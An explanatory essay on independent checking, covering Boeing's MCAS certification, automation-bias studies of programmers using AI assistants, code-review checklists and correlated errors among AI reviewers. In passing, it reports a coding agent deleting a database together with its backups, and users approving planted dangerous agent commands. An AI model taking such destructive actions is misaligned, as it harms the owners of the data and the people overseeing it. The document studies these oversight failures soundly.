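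In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2015, another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that not all of these cases broke FAA rules, because the rules did not always require representatives to pass such information to the FAA.

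In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, but a 2021 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General supports the broader criticism. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

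In March 2016, during certification, Boeing also changed the MCAS software to give it more power at low speed to move the aircraft's stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down. Hours later, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. As with the rods in the Florida bridge, the people whose approval mattered did not review a critical change. Fagan's rule on repeating an inspection after large corrections guards against a similar problem, but it depends on how much of the material has changed, and a small change can be dangerous too.

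More checks of the code against its specification would probably not have helped, because the design itself relied on one sensor. Someone had to question that design, which is the purpose of validation.

Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation, so the MAX crashes don't show that delegation always fails. An outside reviewer might also have known too little about the aircraft to ask about the sensor. But delegation works only if representatives can take a concern to the regulator without risking their careers. An FAA expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing employees, including some of these representatives, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The Senate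 Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that Boeing still allowed some production workers to inspect the quality of their own work.

### What makes review effective, and how much does it help?

Louis Berger was a separate company from the designer, but it lacked the qualifications and time for the review and did not fully review the design. Boeing's representatives knew the aircraft well and saw the problems early, but they worked for the company they were checking and had no clear duty to report outside it. Independence and competence are of little use without each other, and a reviewer also needs the authority to stop the work. These cases also suggest that the designer should not set the reviewer's fee. A client or regulator could choose and pay the reviewer instead, although it might also prefer the cheapest bid.

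Nobody knows how much these arrangements reduce failures. Accident reports leave out the errors that reviewers caught. As with cockpit checklists, DO-178C is so widespread that there is no comparable group of airliners without it. NASA sends its most critical software for independent checks, so the missions that receive them differ from the rest. Fagan measured the results of inspections, but only on a few projects in the 1970s, and he compared inspections with walk-throughs or testing, not with reviewers who were more independent.

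The studies of nurses and radiologists therefore provide better evidence on independent checking than engineering does. An engineering company could run a similar test by planting known errors in a design, then varying how much time reviewers have and whether they had worked on the project. This would show how many planted errors each group caught, but probably not how well they would notice a flaw the testers had never thought of.

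## Do programmers over-rely on code written by AI?

Programmers who use AI assistants can make both of the errors that Skitka's students made. Accepting faulty code despite a warning in the documentation is a commission error, and overlooking a missing check on user input is an omission error. To count these errors, researchers need code whose faults they already know, and few studies of programming have used such code. Most measured how secure the finished programs were, how people read the code or what they said about it.

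### The first security experiment

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, about 85 per cent of them students, up to two hours to write short programs in which a careless answer could let an attacker in. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

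| Secure answers | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

One participant who used the assistant received code that encrypted a message correctly but did not return the tag that reveals tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary, which is an omission error. The assistant also often chose software libraries described as insecure in their own documentation, and people who used them without reading it made a commission error.

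Participants with the assistant were also more confident. On the encryption task, those who wrote insecure code rated its security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for unaided participants whose code was insecure. Participants who trusted the assistant more tended to do worse. On the folder task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. Security experience seems to have helped. On the database task, participants who had it copied about 7 per cent of the assistant's outputs directly into their answers, compared with 25 per cent for those without it.

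The evidence that the aided group wrote less secure code is weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure" suggests. With all five tasks combined and participants' backgrounds taken into account, the p-value is 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. No single task shows a significant difference after the researchers' correction for running several tests. The unaided group was so small that its 21 per cent on the signing task was three people. On the database task, the share of the unaided group who left their code open to attack is given as 7 per cent in the text but 21 per cent in the results table. The difference between the groups is significant only with the lower figure.

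Perry and colleagues cite an earlier, inconclusive controlled study that used a weaker version of Codex and only tasks in C. The C task in their own experiment showed no clear difference either.

The Codex assistant also worked very differently from today's tools. It continued whatever text the user gave it, sometimes answered in JavaScript when the user wanted C, and left people to paste the result into their programs. A current coding agent reads the whole project, edits the files and runs the tests, so the 2022 percentages can't show how often people accept insecure code now. Agents make fewer mistakes, but their users see less of the code as it is written.

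### What an observer calls biased

For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. The programmers used whichever AI tools they liked and thought aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line, running the program or pasting in a suggestion. They checked each action for 15 categories of cognitive bias, which they had drawn up with a psychologist.

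The researchers labelled 983 of the 2,013 actions (48.8 per cent) as biased. The share was 56.4 per cent among actions that involved an AI tool (456 of 808) and 43.7 per cent among the rest (527 of 1,205). The abstract says that AI interactions accounted for 56.4 per cent of the biased actions, but the paper's counts give 46.4 per cent (456 of 983).

A study of programming before AI, which used an older set of categories, labelled 45.7 per cent of programmers' actions as biased. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same categories to their sessions, they got 47.1 per cent. So there is little sign that AI made programmers more biased overall. Programmers were more often biased when they were using AI, but they may have turned to it for the parts of the work they knew least about.

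The labels call for some caution because an observer has to infer why someone pasted in a suggestion. The researchers also settled disagreements by discussion, so it is unclear how often they would have agreed working alone. Some categories have little to do with errors, such as treating a chatbot like a human, which includes thanking it. The category that includes automation bias covers only 102 of the 808 AI actions, or 12.6 per cent.

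Programmers later undid or discarded 29.8 per cent of the biased AI actions and, by a calculation from the published counts, about 29 per cent of the AI actions without a bias label. If the biased actions were mostly mistakes, programmers should have undone them noticeably more often. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that the labels identify mistakes, though it isn't decisive, because programmers don't undo mistakes they never notice.

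The individual cases are more informative. One professional, who did not want to deal with the web page language HTML, asked ChatGPT for a complete solution and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors, about seven minutes later. This approach is quite sensible when a fault produces an error message, but it does not protect against a fault like the missing encryption tag, because the program still runs. Another programmer relied on AI too little. After ChatGPT gave him a faulty answer, he dismissed its later, correct answer because he assumed it was also wrong.

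### A human partner or Copilot

In pair programming, two people work on the same code at one computer and can question each other's proposals. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared six human pairs with seven people who worked alone with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. All 19 were students with programming experience, according to Saarland University's press release on the study, *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025).

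The researchers split the recorded speech into episodes, each on one topic, and classified how each one ended. The outcome was "assimilation" if the person understood what they had learned, and "trust" if they accepted it without fully understanding it. Programmers accepted Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's. However, successful exchanges of knowledge were about as frequent with Copilot as with a human partner, and Copilot sometimes reminded people of steps they had forgotten, such as saving changes to the database.

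Sven Apel, the professor who leads the group, attributes the lack of scrutiny to "a certain degree of complacency". He may be right, but the method could also exaggerate the difference. People in pairs say their doubts aloud because a partner expects an answer, while the recording doesn't capture checks that someone working alone can make silently. The study was also small, and its version of Copilot ran on Codex, like the assistant in the security experiment.

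### Reading code with an AI label

Programmers who let an assistant's suggestions through while writing code might still review a finished change carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Human programmers had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passage was labelled for some reviewers but not others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

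An eye tracker recorded how long reviewers' eyes rested on the code and how far they jumped between rests. Long jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading. The jumps were about as long whether or not the code was labelled as AI-written, but reviewers spent more time looking at the labelled code, up to 60 per cent more when it was complex. So believing that an AI had written the code did not make them read it less carefully.

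Twelve of the 32 participants applied different criteria to code labelled as AI-written, such as paying more attention to its logic or quality, while the other 20 reported no change. Fourteen used the prompt, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Checking against the prompt can reveal that the AI didn't do what it was asked, but not that the request itself was wrong.

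Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether reviewers found them, and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Earlier research had linked looking longer at faulty code with finding more bugs, so the extra time may have helped reviewers find the faults, but the highlighted label and the prompt could also have merely drawn their attention. People who know that an eye tracker is recording them may also read more carefully than they would at work.

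### What programmers say they do

Surveys suggest that reviewers trust code from AI less than code from people. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9 per cent rated their initial trust lower for the AI's pull requests, and 61.1 per cent said they required more evidence before approving them.

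| Share of respondents | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Lower trust also changed how reviewers judged code. They gave more weight to a human author's track record and familiarity with that part of the program, while for AI-written code they cared more about the prompt writer's expertise and about keeping the change small. They were also less likely to treat tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written code, which makes sense if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

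*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. In it, 89.8 per cent said that they regularly verified AI-generated code, and manual review was the most common method, at 78.1 per cent. But 73.0 per cent agreed that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of skills. These answers are compatible, because a person can read every line the AI writes and still feel that they understand the program less well than before.

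The surveys record what programmers say about checking, which is weak evidence of what they do. The pilots who "remembered" instruments confirming a false engine fire show that such reports can be wrong. Some of the gap between the surveys and the experiments may also come from the situation that respondents had in mind. Rahman and colleagues asked about reviewing a submitted change, when programmers are expected to doubt the code. A programmer who prompted the AI wants the code to work and has moved on to the next task.

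*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft, most of whom accepted AI producing work under their oversight. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf. They were more willing to let it make decisions when they found the task more demanding. If programmers act on these preferences, they will give AI the most control over demanding tasks, where mistakes are hardest to see.

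### Approving what an agent wants to do

A coding agent runs commands as well as writing code. These commands can delete files or send data elsewhere, and the agent may ask for permission before each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This alone is not evidence of over-reliance, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse it.

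The contrast between plans and permission requests fits how people divide the work with the agent. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A plan covers what to do, which users have opinions about, while a permission request interrupts them about how to do it.

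To test whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the testers did not know which behaviour the study measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

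This is the clearest measurement of commission errors in AI-assisted programming, because the evidence against the command was in the request itself. The catch rate was much lower than in the flight task, where students rejected about a third of the wrong directives. But the testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like the vigilance problem Bainbridge described, although people who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

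Usage data are consistent with this. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which control the computer directly, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. Another Anthropic study, as reported by The Decoder, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and that more experienced users grant the agent more autonomy. Experienced users may have learned which commands are safe, or they may have stopped looking. Approval logs don't reveal which, and Grigorev's case shows that even a deliberate approval can be wrong.

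### Checking code without understanding it

Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that the main problem is understanding. Someone who works without AI on unfamiliar code has to understand it first, or the change will fail. With AI, the change can pass every automatic check while the person approving it only believes they understand it, and people are poor judges of how well they understand how things work. If Spinellis is right, telling reviewers to be more careful will not help much.

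In a trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) tested whether AI affects the understanding people need to check code. They gave 52 mostly junior engineers 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers used Python regularly but had never used Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to supply the full correct code. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

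The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that a person overseeing an AI needs most. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned to debug.

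How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 per cent, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may simply have been better students.

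The quiz followed within minutes and covered a library that was new to everyone, so it can't show what happens to experienced programmers over years. But the result goes against the commercial interest of the company that published it, which makes it somewhat more credible than the permission figures.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand a program they have just made with an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group had an agent that edited the code directly, and the other had a chatbot that offered only short generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their games with only the chatbot, they performed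 about equally well, even though the agent's users started with better code.

Within the agent group, the seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly, while the six who accepted them automatically by typing their next prompt answered 62 per cent correctly. The careful students had also scored higher on an earlier test of programming knowledge, so care may not explain the whole difference. But they still scored below the average of the students with the chatbot, which suggests that reviewing code carefully does not fully substitute for writing it.

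In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 per cent of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program straight afterwards, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it.

AI can improve learning or reduce it. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

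Carelessness and poor understanding need different remedies. The testers who approved a clearly dangerous command probably did not read it, so fewer approval requests might help. A student who reads the code but doesn't know that a library is insecure would gain little from slowing down, and needs either that knowledge or a reviewer who has it.

### The experiment nobody has run

The closest thing to a direct test of code review is an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. Some revisions were wrong, and the researchers varied how complex the code was and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect. Developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex, just as people followed more wrong suggestions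 on larger mazes.

This suggests that difficulty matters more than the author's name, but seeing a label on code is different from working with an agent that wrote it. A test of automation bias would follow Skitka's design more closely. Programmers would change a project they know, some with an agent and some without, and the researchers would plant faults in the agent's work. Some faults would be visible errors and others missing steps, because programmers might catch commission and omission errors at different rates. The researchers would also count the correct changes that programmers rejected and compare the faults left in both groups' finished programs.

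Such an experiment would be expensive, because experienced programmers cost more than students and a realistic change takes hours to make. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones current agents make, and those change with every new model.

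## Do checklists help people review code?

A checklist might help reviewers catch faults they wouldn't otherwise think to look for. Fagan's inspectors used one, but he measured his inspection method as a whole, so his results can't show what effect the checklist had.

### Unguided reading, checklists and scenarios

In the 1990s, researchers began to test whether checklists help by giving reviewers the same documents with different reading instructions. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes the main approaches. In unguided reading, reviewers rely on their own interests and experience to look for faults. With a checklist, they work through a list of points to examine. In scenario-based reading, they follow step-by-step instructions for finding particular faults. One form of this is perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer takes the viewpoint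 of a particular person, such as a tester or a user.

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested unguided reading, checklists and scenarios on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in a paper of the same title. Both groups looked for faults in requirements documents, which describe what a program must do, rather than in code. Each person searched alone for up to two hours, then met with two teammates to compile a joint list. The document for a water-level monitor had 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26. The researchers had not planted any of them.

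| Average share of faults found | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The ranking was the same in every row, with scenarios first and checklists last, even though the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

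However, members of the scenario teams followed a procedure and each looked for a different kind of fault, while checklist readers all had the same list. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the procedure from that of dividing the work. Teams that started with scenarios also kept them for their second document, so the scenario results may partly reflect a few able teams. The figures for professionals come from only four inspections per method.

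The meetings did not increase the number of faults reported overall. Professionals noticed about 5 per cent of the faults for the first time at the meeting, but left off the joint list about 7 per cent that one of them had already found alone.

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, ran a similar comparison on code with 60 developers at Bosch Telecom. Each developer read one program module with a checklist and another from an assigned perspective. The modules had 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 faults, most of them planted. In the perspective condition, one member of each pair read as a code analyst and the other as a tester. Both had to write something as they read, such as a description of what the code did or a set of test cases.

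Pairs found more faults with perspectives than with checklists in all three runs of the experiment, although the difference in one run could be due to chance. The combined effect was large, about one standard deviation. Perspective readers spent longer in two of the three runs, but needed less time per fault. The experiment had no unguided group, so it can't show whether the checklist helped.

Other studies mostly support scenarios over checklists. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments that favoured perspective-based reading. But Laitenberger and colleagues cite two student experiments in which scenarios like Porter's did no better, possibly because the students had too much to learn at once.

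Evidence that checklists work better than unguided reading is mixed. Hatton's *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (2008) analysed 308 inspections of the same piece of code and found no statistically significant benefit from a checklist. Akinola and Osofisan's *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no difference in faults caught, effort or false alarms. In one student experiment, checklist users found more faults and raised half as many false alarms, according to *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022).

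### An instruction against a checklist

Braz and colleagues ran an experiment on ordinary code review rather than formal inspection. The 150 participants were mostly working developers, and 71 per cent had at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed a 160-line change to a website's user registration system. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the change. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

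The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group simply reviewed the change. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two were told the same and given a checklist based on one from OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security. The general version had 22 items, some of them irrelevant to the change. The tailored version had only the seven that applied, a closer match than a real team could expect. Both versions covered the two flaws.

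| Reviewers who found the flaw | Password in the log | MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction (33 people) | 3% (1) | 21% (7) |
| Security instruction (41) | 46% (19) | 61% (25) |
| Instruction and general checklist (35) | 46% (16) | 57% (20) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist (41) | 46% (19) | 68% (28) |

The instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist improved on it significantly. The paper gives 61 per cent for the tailored list and MD5, but 28 of 41 is 68 per cent. Even the higher figure is only three more people than with the instruction alone. With about 40 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 10 or 15 percentage points, so it rules out a large benefit from the lists but not a modest one.

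Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in the catch rate when a flaw is fairly easy to find. For MD5, the catch rate roughly tripled.

An earlier experiment they cite had a similar result for writing code. None of the 20 students given an ordinary task stored passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 told to write a secure solution did so to some degree.

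The instruction may work less well in everyday use. The "Verify" prompt in Skitka's crew experiment had no effect, and a reminder at the top of every pull request might soon become just as easy to ignore. Telling reviewers that a study is about security also gives them reason to expect that there is something to find. Reviewers who concentrate on security may miss other problems, but Braz and colleagues could not measure this because they had removed other design faults from the change.

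### Why the lists added so little

Some reviewers lacked the knowledge to use the checklist. One participant did not know that MD5 was weak and judged it a good choice. A list can direct such a person to the right line, but they will still approve it. Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Many of those who found the MD5 flaw said they already knew about the problem.

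The checklist seemed to help some people. Of the 76 participants who had it, 32 said it was useful, and one participant reported noticing the password only after reading an item and going back to the log. But reviewers with only the instruction found that flaw just as often, so the item may have prompted people who would have found it anyway.

Code review checklist items are also harder to answer than cockpit ones. A pilot checks that the landing gear is down by looking for three green lights, which are in the same place on every flight and which both pilots can recognize. To answer "Is the user's input validated?", a reviewer has to find every place where the program accepts input, decide which values are acceptable and trace what happens to the rest. The item doesn't explain how to do any of this, and a "yes" is only the reviewer's opinion that the validation is adequate.

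Laitenberger and colleagues made similar criticisms in 1999. Checklists usually contain too many questions, with little guidance on how to answer them. They reflect past faults, so they draw attention away from new kinds. They ask every reviewer to examine everything. They also don't require reviewers to record how they reached an answer, so nobody can repeat the check. Without that record, a colleague can't tell whether a reviewer thought about a question or confirmed it without checking, as pilots and surgical teams sometimes do.

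### Rewriting an item

Porter and Votta show how to turn a checklist question into a procedure. Their checklist asked whether every change from one operating mode to another was fully determined. The matching scenario told the reviewer to list the events the system watches for in each mode, then look for a sequence that would allow it to enter two modes at once. A reviewer who follows these steps produces either a list of events or an example of the fault.

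"Is the user's input validated?" can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose a change adds an order form on which customers type a quantity:

1. List every field in the change that accepts data from outside.
2. Write down the values that each field should accept, such as whole numbers from 1 to 100.
3. Enter 0, 101, a word and nothing at all, and confirm that the program rejects each one before saving anything.

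The reviewer then reports "quantity: 1 to 100, rejected all four", much as Degani and Wiener wanted pilots to call out the flap angle instead of "set". This version can still fail if the reviewer overlooks a field or chooses the wrong limits, but a colleague can see both mistakes. The scenario experiments are the closest evidence that this version would catch more faults, but they are only indirect.

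Once an item is this definite, a machine can often do part or all of the check:

| Vague item | Observable check | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Are passwords stored safely? | The change does not use MD5 or any other banned algorithm | An automatic rule that blocks the change |
| Do the logs reveal private data? | Cause a database error while registering a user with a made-up password, then search the log for that password | An automatic test |
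| Is the user's input validated? | Each field rejects values just outside its written limits | A test tries the values, but a person sets the limits |
| Does the change do what the customer needs? | Use the new feature and compare it with the request | A person |

The rules in the first two rows would have caught both flaws that Braz and colleagues planted. Automatic rules can also flag harmless code. MD5 has safe uses, such as spotting duplicate files, so the rule against it needs exceptions, and someone has to approve them.

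Rule-based tools also find only patterns that somebody has described. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran two such tools on code from coding-agent projects in which a person had already found problems. Semgrep, which searches code for known faulty patterns, reported nothing in four files. Ruff, a similar tool for Python with every rule switched on, flagged a line that catches all errors. It could not identify that the line made the program answer "deny" both when the user refused permission and when the approval system had broken down.

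Teams should therefore automate the items that most resemble a cockpit checklist, leaving reviewers with questions of judgement, where a checklist helps least. Reviewers may also assume that a change is sound because it passes the automatic checks, much as the crew of Northwest 255 apparently relied on their take-off warning.

Checklists may work better for producing something than for judging it. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Testing Checklist Intervention in CS2* that programming students who received a testing checklist wrote significantly better tests, which ran more of the program and caught more of the faults deliberately inserted into it. Students can see whether they have written a test for an empty input, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether they looked properly.

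### Giving AI reviewers a procedure

AI models now review code too, and their users often give them long written procedures. Kwon, an independent researcher, developed one such procedure and tested whether it helped. An engineer with a background in quality assurance read five files from coding-agent projects and recorded eight problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same files under two conditions. In one, it followed a protocol that required it to check design, security, interfaces and maintainability and then challenge its own findings. In the other, it received a short request to find all design and security defects.

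The model fully identified two of the eight problems with the protocol and none without it. But it did both reviews in one session, protocol first, and the grader knew which was which. Kwon repeated the test three times in separate sessions, with a grader who did not know which reviews had used the protocol. The model then scored six out of 24 with the protocol and five with the short request.

A larger test followed, with 184 reviews and an analysis plan fixed in advance. It compared a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with a larger one, Claude Opus 5.5. It also compared a 54-kilobyte protocol with a one-sentence request. The files contained 16 known defects.

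| Change in the share of defects found | Partial matches count | Only full matches count |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol instead of one sentence | −7.3 points (−14.6 to −1.0) | −6.3 points (−15.6 to +2.1) |
| Opus instead of Haiku | +5.2 points (−2.1 to +13.5) | +16.7 points (+7.3 to +26.0) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals. The protocol did no better than one sentence and may have done worse. The larger model found clearly more defects when only full matches counted. The analysis plan did not include a verdict for a protocol that lowered the score, so Kwon recorded the main result as undecided. A repeat with older models also found no advantage for the protocol.

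These results are more credible because they go against a method that Kwon had built. But they cover only one family of models, and four of the 16 defects were found in almost no review. The protocol was much longer than the request, so its length may have cancelled out some benefit from its structure. Kwon leaves open whether Fagan's finding that structured inspection beats a looser meeting holds for AI reviewers. Porter's scenarios may have worked because they divided different tasks among several reviewers, which this test did not do.

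In the first experiment and its repeat, the model never found three of the engineer's eight problems, all in a document that was cut off, badly formatted and full of placeholders. Kwon's conclusion that human and AI reviewers complement each other is plausible, but the answer key contained only problems the engineer had noticed, so the engineer could not have missed any. A fair comparison would need faults that neither reviewer had chosen.

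### Checklists for releasing a change

A release checklist covers the steps between approving a change and giving it to every user. Typical items are a rollback plan (a tested way to return to the previous version) and a staged rollout that starts with a few servers. Unlike a reading checklist, which helps reviewers find faults, a release checklist limits the damage from faults they missed.

Release items can have a visible right answer, like cockpit items, but only if the team words them to test the result, as with the Model 299's elevator. Grigorev could have truthfully ticked "backups exist" before his agent deleted the database and its snapshots together. The item "Someone has restored the database this month from a copy that this command cannot delete" would have exposed the problem.

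A staged rollout can limit the harm from a fault even if nobody has read the code carefully. If the team starts with 2 per cent of users, a fault that crashes the program affects only those users, provided that someone monitors the error rate and stops the rollout, or the release system does so automatically. However, a staged rollout would not have caught either flaw in the registration system, because weak password storage and a password in a log don't cause visible failures.

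The reading experiments tested whether checklists help people find faults while reading, so their null results aren't evidence against release checklists. The evidence for release checklists is mostly indirect and comes from cockpit checks and the Michigan catheter checklist. A comparison of software teams with and without release checklists would be hard to interpret, since a team that adopts one may also improve its tests and monitoring.

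## Can one AI model independently check another's code?

Kwon varied the instructions to an AI reviewer. A team can also vary who does the reviewing, and it has four main options, which differ in how much the reviewer shares with the author:

- The model that wrote the code reviews it in the same session. It still has the whole conversation, including its own reading of the task. If it took "the last 30 days" to include today, the review starts from that reading.
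- The same model reviews the code in a new session. The conversation is gone, but the training is the same, so the model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way again.
- A different model, usually from another company, reviews the code. Its training differs, although AI companies train on much of the same public text and code.
- A person reviews the code with an AI's comments to hand. The person may know what the customer wanted, but may also start from the AI's comments.

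### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or an architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. A team that pairs the two best models from different companies may therefore get less independence than it hoped for. The study covered more than 350 models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites its finding that, on one set of tests, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models guessing randomly among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

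*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compares which calculation problems each model gets right. The highest correlation between two models' results was 0.65, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most others. The comparable figures for pairs of nurses and radiologists were about 0.5. If checking an answer were like solving the problem again, a second model with a correlation of 0.65 would catch only about a third as many of the first one's errors as it would if their errors were independent.

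Later studies found similar overlap on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

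*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of students. The researchers combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. On a million further inputs, 27 programs never failed. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if failures were independent.

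Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. Using different tools did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 65 per cent of pairs from the same tool and 55 per cent of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

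Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, or about threefold, whereas voting among the students' programs had cut failures 15- to 20-fold. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures.

### A different model or a better one?

Most teams don't have several models write the same program. They have one write it and another read it. Song tested this with 30 items that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted five errors in each. Reviewers examined every item three times under each of ten conditions, including these:

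| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same session, repeated review | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, new session | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |
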